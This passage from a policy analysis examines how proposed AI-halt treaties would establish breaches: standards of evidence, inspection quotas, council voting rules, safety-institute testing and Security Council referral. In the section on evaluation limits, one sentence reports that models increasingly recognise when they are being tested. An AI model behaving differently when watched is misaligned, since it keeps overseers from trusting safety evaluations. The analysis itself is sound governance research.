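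The MIRI clause therefore copies a procedure with no record of success or failure. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some cheating, though this is hard to establish. The July 2025 update shows how much preparation a short-notice visit needs. Twenty-eight years after the convention took effect, 51 of its 193 members had not designated points of entry for inspectors, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. Inspectors under an AI treaty are supposed to get access within a day, so they would need entry points and visa arrangements in place from the start.

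States that have strong evidence may also prefer not to request an inspection. In April 2018 the United States led a missile strike on sites that it linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses a question from Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross International, who asked why Washington had not requested an inspection of these sites if it had enough specific intelligence to bomb them. The MIRI drafts would also let states use force without first requesting an inspection. Article XII lists steps that should normally come before force, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but it does not include inspection.

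### What "credible" could mean

The drafts set different standards of evidence for different decisions. A challenge inspection requires "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. Protective Actions, which include military force, require "credible evidence" that someone is working, or is about to work, towards ASI in breach of the treaty. A breach finding has no standard of evidence, since Article XI applies if the council "determines there was a violation". Neither draft defines "credible".

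Legal systems usually require stronger proof when the consequences are more serious. Police need reasonable grounds to search a house. Someone who sues for damages must usually show that the claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. International courts apply a similar idea to states. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice ruled in 2007 that charges of exceptional gravity require "fully conclusive" evidence.

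"Credible" is hard to place on this scale because it describes whether a source deserves belief, not how probable the accusation is. An engineer's detailed account of a hidden server hall may be credible but mistaken. This low standard seems about right for inspections, and a court would probably read it as something like reasonable grounds. Raising it would also weaken protection for informants, since Article X uses the same phrase to define which whistleblowers it protects.

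The low standard is much more worrying for Protective Actions. The change from "information" to "evidence" suggests something that others can examine, such as documents or images, but the wording does not specify how much of it a state needs. One government could take the phrase to mean that a breach is more likely than not, while another could accept a single satellite image that its analysts find persuasive.

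The text sets no standard of proof for a breach finding, so a council member could demand near certainty when an ally is accused and accept rumours about an enemy without contradicting the text. Because Article XII does not depend on a finding, a state could lawfully bomb a data centre on less proof than the council might demand for a reprimand.

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention does not set a standard of proof either, but it has two procedural rules that would help. The inspected state must make every reasonable effort to show that it has complied, so it cannot simply wait for others to prove their case. Both sides also receive the inspectors' report and may take part in the council's review of it. In the MIRI drafts, the inspectors report to the council, and the accused has no stated right to see or answer the report.

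### False alarms and the inspection quota

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when breaches are rare. Suppose a country has 400 industrial sites that use a lot of power, one of which hides a forbidden data centre. Analysts abroad have a remote test that flags 90% of sites with a forbidden data centre and 5% of sites without one. The test would probably flag the hidden data centre, but it would also flag about 20 other sites. These numbers are invented, but the problem is realistic, because aluminium smelters and desalination plants use about as much electricity as large data centres. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter to check that nobody has converted it.

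If one of 400 sites is guilty, a test that flags 90% of guilty sites and 5% of innocent ones would wrongly flag about 20 sites (399 × 0.05). A flagged site therefore has about a 4% chance of being guilty (0.9 / (0.9 + 20)).

Twenty false alarms would use up that country's yearly quota of 20 inspections. If analysts ran the test only once a year, inspectors would probably still reach the site in violation, because they could visit nearly all of the roughly 21 flagged sites. But intelligence services watch all year, and four rounds of testing with independent errors would produce about 80 false alarms, four times the quota. A state hiding a violation could also use up the inspections deliberately by making harmless buildings look suspicious.

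A positive result from one such test should therefore not count as credible evidence to justify an attack, although it may well justify a visit. Further positive results raise the odds of guilt quickly. The odds start at 1 to 399, and each positive result from an independent test of the same quality multiplies them by 18 (0.9 / 0.05).

| Independent tests that flag the site | Probability that it is guilty |
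|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 94% |

If "credible evidence" means more likely than not, two such tests would fall just short and three would be more than enough, provided the tests are independent. A smelter looks suspicious in both a thermal image and electricity records because it uses a lot of power, so the two together prove little more than one. An engineer's testimony would add more. The calculation also assumes that some site is in breach. If the chance of that were only one in ten, the probability that a site flagged by a single test was in breach would be below half a percent.

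A visit would usually show whether a site contains hidden chips, since a data centre is unmistakable from the inside. That is a good reason to make inspections easy to obtain and to require more proof for anything harsher. The MIRI drafts instead limit the number of inspections and put them to a vote, while allowing a state to use force without prior approval.

### Evidence that states will not show

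A government may have to keep its best evidence secret to protect the way it was collected. A sharp image shows what its satellites can see, and an intercepted message reveals to the other side which line is insecure. Intelligence services that share material commonly follow a "third party rule", under which the recipient may not pass it on without the originator's permission. The notes to both drafts suggest that the treaty's staff could adopt similar practices.

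Sharing intelligence with inspectors has worked before. According to the notes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states gave the International Atomic Energy Agency satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, and intelligence also led the agency to require a special inspection in North Korea. The agency's staff face criminal penalties for leaks, which presumably made governments more willing to share information with them.

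The November draft makes it very difficult to trust the technical body with secret evidence. A paragraph in Article X, which was not in the September draft, requires the body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. If Japan handed over an intercepted message about a hidden data centre in China, the Chinese government would get a copy and could start looking for the leak. A Chinese whistleblower would also be in greater danger. Another paragraph of the same article protects informants' identities, but the draft does not settle which paragraph prevails.

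A careful intelligence service would probably tell the technical body where to look but not how it knew. That could be enough if the council accepts a tip without its source as credible information and sends inspectors. Every member could then examine the inspectors' photographs and measurements. If the council refuses, the accuser can still act alone on its secret evidence under Article XII. It would have to publish a statement naming its target and purpose, but not its proof. Other governments would then have no way to tell a justified attack from one based on intelligence as poor as that about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

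## Findings made by a council of states

Both MIRI drafts have an Executive Council decide whether a state has broken the treaty, and their articles on disputes are almost identical. The September draft gives this decision to 15 states, but the November draft gives it to the United States and China, the two countries best placed to break the treaty.

### Fifteen members or two

*Article III* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies reserves five of the council's 15 seats in the September draft for the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France), but without the veto they have at the UN. The other ten members come from all regions of the world and serve two-year terms, and five are elected each year.

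A Conference of the Parties, in which every member state has one vote, elects these ten. It meets at least once a year, sets policy and the budget, and considers "compliance matters reported by the Executive Council". The draft does not specify whether the Conference can overturn a breach finding or take up a case that the council has chosen not to report.

The notes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* trace this structure to the OPCW, which also has a conference, a council and a secretariat, and to the governing board of the IAEA. The IAEA's board includes the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, both worldwide and in each region. The September draft adopts the regional spread but has no similar rule for the countries most advanced in AI. France would have a permanent seat, but the Netherlands, home of the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines, would have to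 win an election.

The November draft has a council but no Conference. The council "initially consists" of the United States and China, which must agree on all "proactive" decisions. Either can also veto the technical body's decisions. They may invite other Parties to join a debate and see sensitive information, but those Parties cannot vote.

| | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 states, five of them permanent | United States and China at first |
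| Quorum | 10 | None stated |
| Breach finding | Majority | Consensus, if a finding counts as "proactive" |
| Veto | None | Each member |
| Meeting of all Parties | At least once a year | Review conference every three years |
| Changing the voting rules | Any Party can block | Consensus of the council |
| Budget | All Parties pay | Council members pay |

The draft does not define "proactive". The next sentence of Article III provides that, without consensus, "the proposed changes are not adopted", which suggests that the word refers to new rules and policies. A ruling on a state's past conduct is not obviously a change. This makes little difference for now, because the council has two members and a majority would require both. If a third member joined, the definition could determine whether two members could rule against the other.

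### Six votes or eight

Article III of the September draft requires "a majority" for every decision without a voting rule of its own, including a breach finding. This could mean a majority of the members who vote or of the whole council. With the minimum of ten members present, six votes would be enough under the first reading, but the second would require eight.

| Members present | Majority of those voting, no abstentions | Majority of those voting, four abstentions | Majority of the whole council |
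|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 12 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| 15 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

The third column assumes that abstentions do not count as votes, which is the usual practice in international bodies, though the draft does not make this clear.

The rest of the text supports both readings. For changes to technical rules, Article III requires a majority of members "present and voting". A lawyer for an accused state could argue that the drafters deliberately left those words out of the general rule. But according to the notes to the draft, its voting procedures follow the IAEA's Statute, which counts only members present and voting for most decisions. This makes it more likely that the drafters meant the lower count.

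Under the lower count, with ten members present, the council could declare a state in breach with fewer votes than it would need to send inspectors there. Article X requires a majority "of the Executive Council" to approve a challenge inspection, which most naturally means eight votes. The draft is also stricter about some less serious decisions, requiring a two-thirds majority to appoint the Director-General or to allow an exception to the training limits for, say, medical technology.

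Requiring ten votes for a breach finding would be more consistent, but it would let six members protect a state that had cheated. Six members can already prevent any decision by staying away, since the remaining nine are too few for a quorum. A majority of the whole council seems a reasonable compromise, because it prevents a small group from finding a state in breach when few members attend.

Votes on compliance can be close enough for the voting rules to matter. In September 2005, the IAEA's 35-member board found by 22 votes to 1 that Iran had not complied with its nuclear safeguards agreement. Twelve members abstained, including Russia and China. In June 2025, the board reached a similar finding with 19 votes, one more than a bare majority of its members. The same share of a 15-member council would be about eight votes.

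### Three test accusations

Suppose the United States accuses China of hiding a data centre. In the September council, Britain and France might side with Washington and Russia with Beijing. If all 15 members voted, the United States would then need five of the ten elected members to reach eight votes. China could vote in its own defence and would lobby hard, but it could still lose. In the November council, China could block a finding by withholding its consent.

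If an engineer reported a secret training run in Texas, Uruguay could accuse the United States and demand an explanation under either draft. Under the September draft, it could then ask the council for a ruling, even if it had no seat there. A ruling against the United States would be possible, but at least eight governments would have to vote for it. Many of them would depend on American trade or military protection, and the draft does not provide for a secret ballot.

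Under the November draft, the United States would help judge Uruguay's case even though it is the accused. It could block both the finding and an invitation for Uruguay to attend the session. Uruguay's best hope would be to interest China, which would receive the engineer's information from the technical body and could investigate with its own intelligence services. China could publish what it learned, but its conclusion would be a rival's accusation, with no more legal standing than Uruguay's.

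Finally, the United States and China might both accuse a small state. In the November council, their two votes are enough, so they could decide the case themselves. The accused could reply to the initial complaint but would have no right to attend the council's meeting. In the September council, they would need at least six more votes if all 15 members voted, or four more if only ten attended and a majority of those voting was enough. This gives the accused some protection, but less if all five permanent members vote together, because they would need only three elected members for a majority of the whole council, or one for a majority of ten.

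| Accusation | September council | November council |
|---|---|---|
| United States against China | China could lose the vote | China can block a finding |
| Small state against the United States | The United States could lose the vote | The United States can block a finding |
| United States and China against a small state | They need other members' votes | They can decide alone |

The founders could also block findings against other countries. China could prevent a finding against Pakistan, and the United States could prevent one against Israel. In practice, the November council could rule only against states that neither great power wished to protect. A founder could also use its veto over the technical body to cancel an order to pause a suspicious training run on its own territory, before the question of a breach arose.

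Neither draft requires an accused council member to stand aside. The September draft could easily add such a rule. Excluding China from a vote on its own conduct would still leave 14 states to decide, and excluding its accuser as well would leave 13. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes both when its council votes on whether to stop an inspection.

Recusal doesn't work on a council of two. If China stood aside when the United States accused it, the United States alone would judge its own accusation. If both stood aside, nobody would be left to judge. A recusal rule for the November draft would therefore need other states to act as judges, either as extra council members or on a separate panel. MIRI's May 2026 summary suggests that the council may serve as a "neutral arbitrator" in disputes. It could do so between two smaller countries, but not in a case against one of its own members.

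### The case for starting with two

Scher and colleagues argue that the smaller council reflects how power is actually distributed. No halt could work without the United States and China, and each would have a large say in the restrictions whatever the treaty's terms. The two could also change the agreement faster than a large group of states could, for instance to lower the limits when training methods improve.

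Another reason is autonomy. Under the September draft, states would entrust verification to an international agency. According to its notes, some may find this politically impossible or may doubt the agency's independence from its strongest members, and a bilateral arrangement between the United States and China is an alternative. The November draft takes up that idea in Article X, under which each power runs its own verification using its existing intelligence services, because Scher and colleagues expect that neither would rely on anyone else's analysis.

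The drafters could accept a council whose founders, the United States and China, can veto findings against themselves, because the veto would make little difference when neither power would obey a ruling it rejected. If American analysts concluded that China was cheating, a vote by 15 states would not change their minds, and they would expect the American government to respond whether or not the council agreed.

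The argument is strong for the two founders' own decisions, but other states can use a finding too. Japan or Germany might have to decide whether to join American sanctions against China and might not want to rely on American intelligence alone. A finding by a majority of 15 states after an inspection would give them better grounds for that decision. It would also be harder for a founder to use an accusation as a pretext, because the council could publicly reject a weak case.

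The argument that a smaller council would act faster has a similar limit. Two governments that agree can act within hours, but the November draft has no procedure for ending a disagreement between them. The September draft allows the council to vote, and requires a vote on technical changes if members have not reached consensus within 24 hours. The November draft's smaller council would therefore probably be faster at changing a threshold but slower at deciding whether China or the United States had exceeded it, and it might never decide.

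A further defence is that rivals can cooperate against a serious enough danger. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to military alliances such as those between the Western powers and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, and between the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan. These examples make it more plausible that Washington and Beijing could sign a treaty, but they are weaker evidence that the two could judge each other. The wartime allies were fighting an outside enemy, whereas the most dangerous developer under a halt treaty might be one of its members.

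The essay also describes a plausible future in which one of the two powers is fairly confident that ASI would kill everyone, while the other has only enough doubt to hesitate. The less worried government would hold half the votes on a council that needs consensus. It might regard an oversized training run as a minor infraction, or decide that a confrontation over the run was more dangerous than the run. The two members could therefore deadlock even over a violation by a third country that neither wanted to protect.

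### A missile treaty without a judge

One precedent for the November design is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries checked each other's compliance, including by inspecting each other's bases, and by 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Two rivals can evidently carry out a demanding agreement without a judge as long as both want it to succeed.

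The INF Treaty set up a Special Verification Commission where the two governments could discuss complaints, but the commission could not rule against either of them. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, including one about the launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania. The commission met in 2016 and 2017 without resolving the dispute.

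Evidence was part of the problem, because the United States withheld many details to protect its sources and did not publicly identify the missile as the 9M729 until 2017. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it presented as the missile's launch container and gave the range as 480 kilometres, just under the limit. American officials did not attend, since looking at a parked missile would not show how far it could fly. The United States left the treaty on August 2, 2019, five years after its first public accusation. Scher and colleagues note that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty either.

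During those years, other governments had to decide for themselves whom to believe. The NATO allies jointly endorsed the American accusation only in December 2018. A ruling by a neutral body might have persuaded them sooner and put more pressure on Russia. But it might not have saved the treaty. Russia could have rejected the ruling, and the United States had another reason to leave, since China was not a Party and had many missiles of the forbidden type.

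New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a similar commission. In January 2023 the United States reported that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections. Russia suspended its participation the following month, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Both cases suggest that a forum for two rivals can handle practical problems but can do little once one of them decides to stop cooperating.

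An AI dispute might be easier to settle than the one over the 9M729 missile. An inspector who finds 1,000 undeclared chips has direct evidence of a breach, whereas evidence of a missile's range comes from tests that may have taken place years earlier. But under the November draft, a founding state accused of hiding chips could veto the inspection that would settle the question. Its accuser could then take Protective Actions, which Article XII of the draft allows without a finding. The INF Treaty offered no such option, and in that respect a deadlock could be more dangerous than it was in 2019.

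### Legitimacy and equal treatment

Countries outside the council can also object that the November draft gives them less say than the founders in how its limits are applied. The draft sets the same training limits for every country, whereas the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five states keep their weapons. But a founder can prevent a finding against itself, while every other country must accept the judgment of two foreign governments.

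The governments on the council can also amend the treaty by agreement among themselves, while other Parties can only make recommendations. Under the September draft, by contrast, an amendment needs either the acceptance of every Party or a recommendation from the council that no Party rejects within 90 days. This rule may be too rigid for a fast-moving technology, but it prevents a few states from changing everyone else's obligations.

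The two founders could use these powers to exempt themselves. They could raise the training limits by consensus, or support an exception for a joint project that the Director-General judged safe. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Coalition* hoped for something similar, with the United States and China keeping human-level AI out of everyone else's hands and promising their allies a share of the benefits. The November draft is meant to stop the founders too, but a government such as India's or Brazil's could reasonably worry that the founders would come to use its rules to keep human-level AI for themselves. Under the September draft, an exception for a joint project would need ten votes.

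Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it is not a UN member and could probably not join the treaty. Both MIRI drafts suggest that it declare itself bound by the rules, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the November draft, China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, would hold one of the two votes on whether Taiwan had complied. Taiwan would have to rely on the United States to block an unfair finding.

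One reply to these objections is that states accept inequality when they gain enough in return. The NPT, for example, has 191 Parties despite its openly unequal terms. An AI treaty would offer its members access to chips that non-Parties could not have. Its council members would also pay the whole budget, which weakens other countries' claim to a say in how the technical body spends it. Scher and colleagues add that the council could later include other states with significant power or influence over AI development.

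These are better reasons for small states to join than to trust a finding. Under the NPT, the IAEA's board judges compliance, and it has 35 members, none with a veto, rather than two nuclear powers. As a compromise, the United States and China could run the technical side of the treaty, where speed matters most, while a larger group judged accusations. The founders might refuse to let others judge them, but even a larger group that ruled only on other states would reduce the inequality between those states and their judges.

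### Enlarging the council and ending a deadlock

The November draft sets no criteria or timetable for adding members to the council and gives states no right to apply. Changing the governance structure requires an amendment, so the United States and China would both have to approve each new member. MIRI describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of those two countries.

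Adding members would make the council represent more of the world, but it would also worsen the accountability problem unless the voting rule changed. If the council decides by consensus, each new member, such as India, could block findings against itself and its friends.

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe also worked by consensus, which let an accused state block action against itself. In January 1992 its members agreed that it could act without the consent of a state guilty of clear, gross and uncorrected violations of its commitments, a rule known as "consensus minus one". They used the rule that July to suspend Yugoslavia. On an AI council of five or more, it would let the remaining members decide a case against one of their own, but an ally of the accused state could still block the decision by refusing its consent.

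Abstentions could make consensus easier to reach. In many international bodies, consensus means only that nobody formally objects. If the November draft uses the word this way, China could abstain and let a finding against a friendly country pass without endorsing it, much as it did on Iran in 2005. If consensus requires active agreement, an abstention would work as a veto. The draft does not specify which meaning applies.

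Neither draft requires the council to give reasons for a breach finding or to publish how its members voted. Without reasons, an accused state would struggle to know what it must correct, and other countries could not tell whether the council treats similar cases alike. Article IV of the September draft partly remedies this. If the agency determines that a declared training run violates the treaty, it must give all Parties enough information to judge for themselves. The November draft replaces this with a duty to give the United States and China information about declared runs.

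Perhaps the most important question left open is how to treat a deadlock. If China blocked a finding against itself, it could correctly claim that the council had not found a breach, and the United States could correctly claim that only China's own vote had prevented such a finding. The November draft does not specify whether the accusation lapses, stays open or can return with new evidence. The September draft has a milder version of the same problem, since a motion may fail by one vote because states doubted the evidence or simply because a few were absent.

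Scher and colleagues hope the council will work fast enough for states to wait for its rulings before resorting to Protective Actions. A treaty could encourage them to wait by making a deadlock automatically trigger an inspection or refer the case to a wider group of states. The November draft provides no further step after a deadlock, so the accuser has no reason to keep waiting.

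## Findings made by safety institutes, a future agency or the Security Council

A council of governments can deadlock because its members have a stake in the outcome. The Existential Risk Observatory's conditional treaty instead gives the main judgement to scientists at AI safety institutes. The compute-cap draft refers suspected breaches to the UN Security Council and leaves the creation of an expert agency for later. Neither text has a procedure for declaring that a state has broken the treaty.

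### How the conditional treaty would stop a training run

Scholefield and colleagues recommend that safety institutes start by setting a computation threshold, to which they can add other measures. Cloud companies would report how much computing power each customer uses, so officials could see when a developer is nearing the threshold.

The institutes or other public bodies test models above the threshold during development, at intervals that the institutes approve. Testers measure dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and try to provoke harmful behaviour. They can examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers, and with the fullest access they can retrain it to see what it can do. Accredited private auditors can check the developer's security and management. The institutes may also demand a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risks stay below a set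 level.

If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk of loss of control, another kind of malfunction or deliberate misuse, the state should ensure that its development is paused. Barten's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (2025), which announced the proposal, leaves harms such as mass unemployment and extreme inequality for later research, so an institute could not have a model's development paused on those grounds.

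The recommendations are unclear about what happens if the institutes test a model and cannot tell whether it poses an unacceptable risk, which is likely to be common. They require the institutes to be convinced that the model does not pose such a risk, so training would pause unless the developer could convince them. But they call for a pause only if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk, so training would continue unless the institutes could establish the danger.

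Researchers disagree about who should carry the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues note that Luca Righetti assumes policymakers will need proof of danger, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide evidence of safety, as other high-risk industries do. Putting the burden on developers fits the treaty's purpose better, but it would also make pauses much more frequent. The treaty would then be more like the outright bans it is supposed to be a milder alternative to.

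### A dangerous model and a broken promise

A safety institute's finding about a model does not imply that anyone broke the rules, because a company can follow every rule and still produce a model that the testers consider too dangerous. The state breaches the treaty only if it then allows the work to continue.

| | Finding about a model | Finding about a state |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the risk unacceptable? | Did the government make the developer stop? |
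| Evidence | Tests, audits, safety case | Inspections, power use, chip records, informants |
| Who decides | Safety institutes | Nobody named |
| What follows | The state should ensure a pause | Nothing specified |

If the American institute found that a half-trained model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the White House might still tell the company to continue, for fear of falling behind China. The abstract of Scholefield and colleagues' paper gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", which suggests that the White House would be defying a binding order. But the paper's recommendations leave "ultimate responsibility" for enforcement, including pauses, with the states. An institute has no police to enforce a pause, so in practice the government would decide.

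Other countries could probably find out that training had continued. The recommendations include monitoring energy use and inspecting sites, possibly through an international institution to reduce suspicion between states. They do not specify who would receive the inspectors' report or rule on it. The Observatory's original 2024 version had no rule for a state that refused monitoring or inspection, and relied on the signatories' interest in checking on each other.

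Self-interest might be enough to make a government act on a safety institute's finding, as long as the government believes it. A president who thought a model could escape human control would have good reason to stop it without a treaty. The treaty matters more when a government doubts the finding or expects its rival to ignore a similar one. Other states would then need an agreed way to establish that the government had broken its promise.

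A pause would also need a definition. A developer might stop the training run but keep improving the unfinished model with small amounts of extra training, or start a new model using the same methods. The recommendations refer to "development", which could cover the extra training, but a new model would presumably need its own tests before anyone could object to it.

### When institutes disagree or answer to the accused

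The network of institutes has no voting rule, and the choice of rule could matter as much as the quality of the tests. Suppose, using invented figures, that three institutes test each model and their errors are independent. Each recognises a dangerous model 70% of the time and wrongly judges a safe one dangerous 10% of the time.

| Rule for a pause | Dangerous models paused | Safe models paused |
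|---|---|---|
| The home country's institute decides alone | 70% | 10% |
| Any one of the three can order it | 97% | 27% |
| Two of the three must agree | 78% | 3% |
| All three must agree | 34% | 0.1% |

A two-thirds rule misses fewer dangerous models and stops fewer safe ones than a single institute does, which is a good argument for a network. A government that thought a single mistake could kill everyone might still prefer to let any institute order a pause, even though that would also stop about a quarter of the safe models. These gains shrink if the institutes' errors are not independent, and three teams that use the same tests will tend to miss the same dangers.

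Several institutes may not be able to judge the same model. Scholefield and colleagues report an argument that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, because the testers need deep access and security clearances. The institutes would then have to recognise each other's results. The treaty would ideally also cover military models, which a defence ministry is unlikely to let foreign scientists retrain. The American institute would then judge American models and a Chinese body would judge Chinese ones, which is the least reliable arrangement for a treaty between rivals.

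In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This shows that two public bodies can examine the same model, but the institutes belonged to allied countries, the companies were willing, and neither institute could stop a release.

Public institutes don't depend on the companies' profits, but they do depend on their governments. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it new tasks, including guarding against burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments. An institute with those instructions would find it awkward to tell an American company to stop training a model under a treaty with China.

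ControlAI proposes a law that would make the American institute a permanent, independent regulator outside its department. In a brief for other countries, it also wants institutes to become national regulators with powers to enforce safety standards. Such a law would protect staff from a minister's sudden order, but it would reassure other countries less, because a legislature can repeal it and a government can choose whom to appoint.

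China's position is less clear. Scholefield and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. In February 2025 Chinese research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes, but it is a network of existing organisations, not a regulator. The Chinese government would have to nominate a body to make the findings, and nothing in the recommendations would stop it from choosing a compliant one.

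Full independence from the Communist Party is probably not achievable, but may not be necessary. The IAEA conducts inspections in China's civil nuclear sector alongside Chinese agencies that answer to ministries. Foreign governments don't have to trust those agencies completely, because outsiders can check part of their work. For AI, this would mean letting foreign scientists repeat at least some of the tests, which again raises the problem of access.

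Scholefield and colleagues mention regional institutes that could support countries short of money or expertise. A smaller state that relied on one might get a more neutral judgement than a state with its own institute, because no single government would control a regional institute. The states with the most dangerous models would also have the strongest national institutes.

### How far experts can judge the risk

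The main argument for expert judgement is that experts assess the danger itself. A FLOP limit stops harmless models and misses dangerous ones that need little computation, whereas testers can at least try to tell them apart. Other scientists can also check a result by repeating the test, while a diplomat's vote may depend on alliances or trade. A state gives up little until a verdict goes against it, so it might sign a conditional treaty years before it would accept a ban.

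The science of evaluating AI systems is still immature. According to Scholefield and colleagues, nobody knows how to create evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. Rewording a question can greatly change a model's score, and testers cannot list every way a system might cause harm. Scholefield and colleagues also quote the British institute's own statement that evaluations cannot provide confident assurance that a system is safe. Since that statement, models have more often recognised when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of safety.

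Test results can overstate or understate the danger a model poses. Righetti argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer every question about biology and still be unable to guide a novice through the laboratory work. A failed test is reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's full ability, and they often cannot be sure they did.

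Righetti proposes starting from evidence that would convince policymakers and working backwards. One example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon. A government would find a positive result hard to dismiss. Loss of control has no obvious equivalent, because an experiment that let a powerful model escape would itself cause the harm.

A numerical limit would still require judgement. Scholefield and colleagues cite the American nuclear regulator's goal of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The Observatory's 2024 version mentioned a limit of 0.002% a year for loss of control, which is five times stricter. To show with 95% confidence, from observation alone, that reactors meet even the nuclear goal would take about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage (3 / 0.0001). All the world's power reactors together have run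 for less time than that.

When engineers lack such a record, they calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of a neural network. An institute that declared the risk of losing control to be above or below 0.002% would therefore be giving an informed opinion, and an accused government could easily find a respected scientist who disagreed.

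Safety institutes are still worth including in a treaty, since they could identify some clear dangers that a FLOP count would miss. They are less reliable at judging that a model is safe. A treaty could ban training above a fixed amount of computation, which would cover the models that nobody can assess, and let the institutes decide about smaller ones. Scholefield and colleagues instead propose a treaty that would need the institutes to be right about the largest models, where the evidence is likely to be poorest.

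### Reporting suspicions to the Security Council

The compute-cap draft involves the UN Security Council, an existing political body that can impose sanctions and authorise force. Article II.5 of Miotti's text requires each state to report to the Council any case in which it suspects "an individual or group" of developing or using highly dangerous AI, or of trying to. States must also investigate "credible threats", but the duty to report is not limited to credible threats, so states would have to report even a weak suspicion.

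The duty covers only highly dangerous systems, so an oversized training run for an apparently harmless model might not count. The words "individual or group" also fit a company or a criminal gang better than a government. Article VIII requires states to report "suspected noncompliance with the Treaty", which would include a government's own conduct, but it does not specify a recipient. It also sets up a hotline between leaders, which a state might use to raise a suspicion directly with the government it suspects.

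The draft does not ask the Council to decide anything once it has a report. Under the UN Charter, the Council can investigate a dispute and can determine that a situation threatens international peace, but neither step would be a finding that the treaty was breached. The Council might not consider a forbidden model a threat to peace, even if the model breaks the treaty. It might also see a threat in the actions of a company whose state never signed, where there would be no breach to find.

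The Council would also have no technical staff to assess a training run. Nuclear cases usually reach it after IAEA inspectors have reported and the agency's board has voted, as happened with Iran in 2006. Under the compute-cap draft, there would be no comparable expert body until states agreed to create one.

If Japan reported that a Chinese laboratory was close to human-level AI, a Security Council resolution in response would need nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for settling it peacefully, though members have often ignored this. The rule does not apply to decisions on sanctions or force, so China could lawfully veto those. The United States could do the same if China accused an American company.

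The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, could therefore veto any binding Security Council response to a breach by themselves or their allies, as could Russia, Britain and France. MIRI's November draft instead gives two states a veto over findings of a breach.

If a veto blocks the Security Council, the UN General Assembly can still take up the matter, but it can only recommend action. After Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Council called an emergency session of the Assembly, a procedural step that cannot be vetoed. On March 2 the Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. An accuser under the compute-cap draft could seek a similar vote, which might persuade undecided countries to join sanctions but could not oblige anyone to shut down a data centre.

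Miotti names the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and TAISC as models, but the reporting clause most resembles Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, which lets a state complain to the Security Council that another has broken the convention. The convention took effect in 1975, but no state used Article VI until October 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological programmes in Ukrainian laboratories. Russia's proposal for an investigation received two votes in favour, its own and China's. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

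The complaint would have failed even without a veto because so few members supported it. That is mildly reassuring about false accusations, but it is poor evidence that the Council could handle a true one. Members had to vote on a technical question with no standing inspectorate to advise them, and most abstained.

The Council can create its own investigators when the permanent members agree. In 2015 it set up a joint team with the OPCW to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let their own staff identify those responsible. The existence of a specialised agency gave states another way to identify those responsible after the veto, but under the compute-cap draft no such agency would exist at first.

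It's also doubtful that the Council wants this role. On December 31, 2025, Slovenia issued a statement on AI with the support of fellow members France, Denmark and Greece. The four countries promised to keep following AI's implications for peace and security but took no position on how to govern it. The other 11 members, including the United States and China, did not join the statement. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, attributes its cautious wording to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

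### An agency that does not exist yet

Under Article VI of the compute-cap draft, states would negotiate the creation of an agency whose main purpose would be to verify compliance and ensure effective enforcement. The agency would also adjust the thresholds, and could lift the ban on the largest systems if it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and ASI safely.

The draft leaves negotiators to decide who sits on the agency's board, how members vote, whether an accused state can take part, and whether the agency can declare a breach or only report facts. It sets no deadline. Article V also leaves the rules for visits by independent investigators to later talks, so until then an accused state could refuse to let anyone in without breaking a clear rule.

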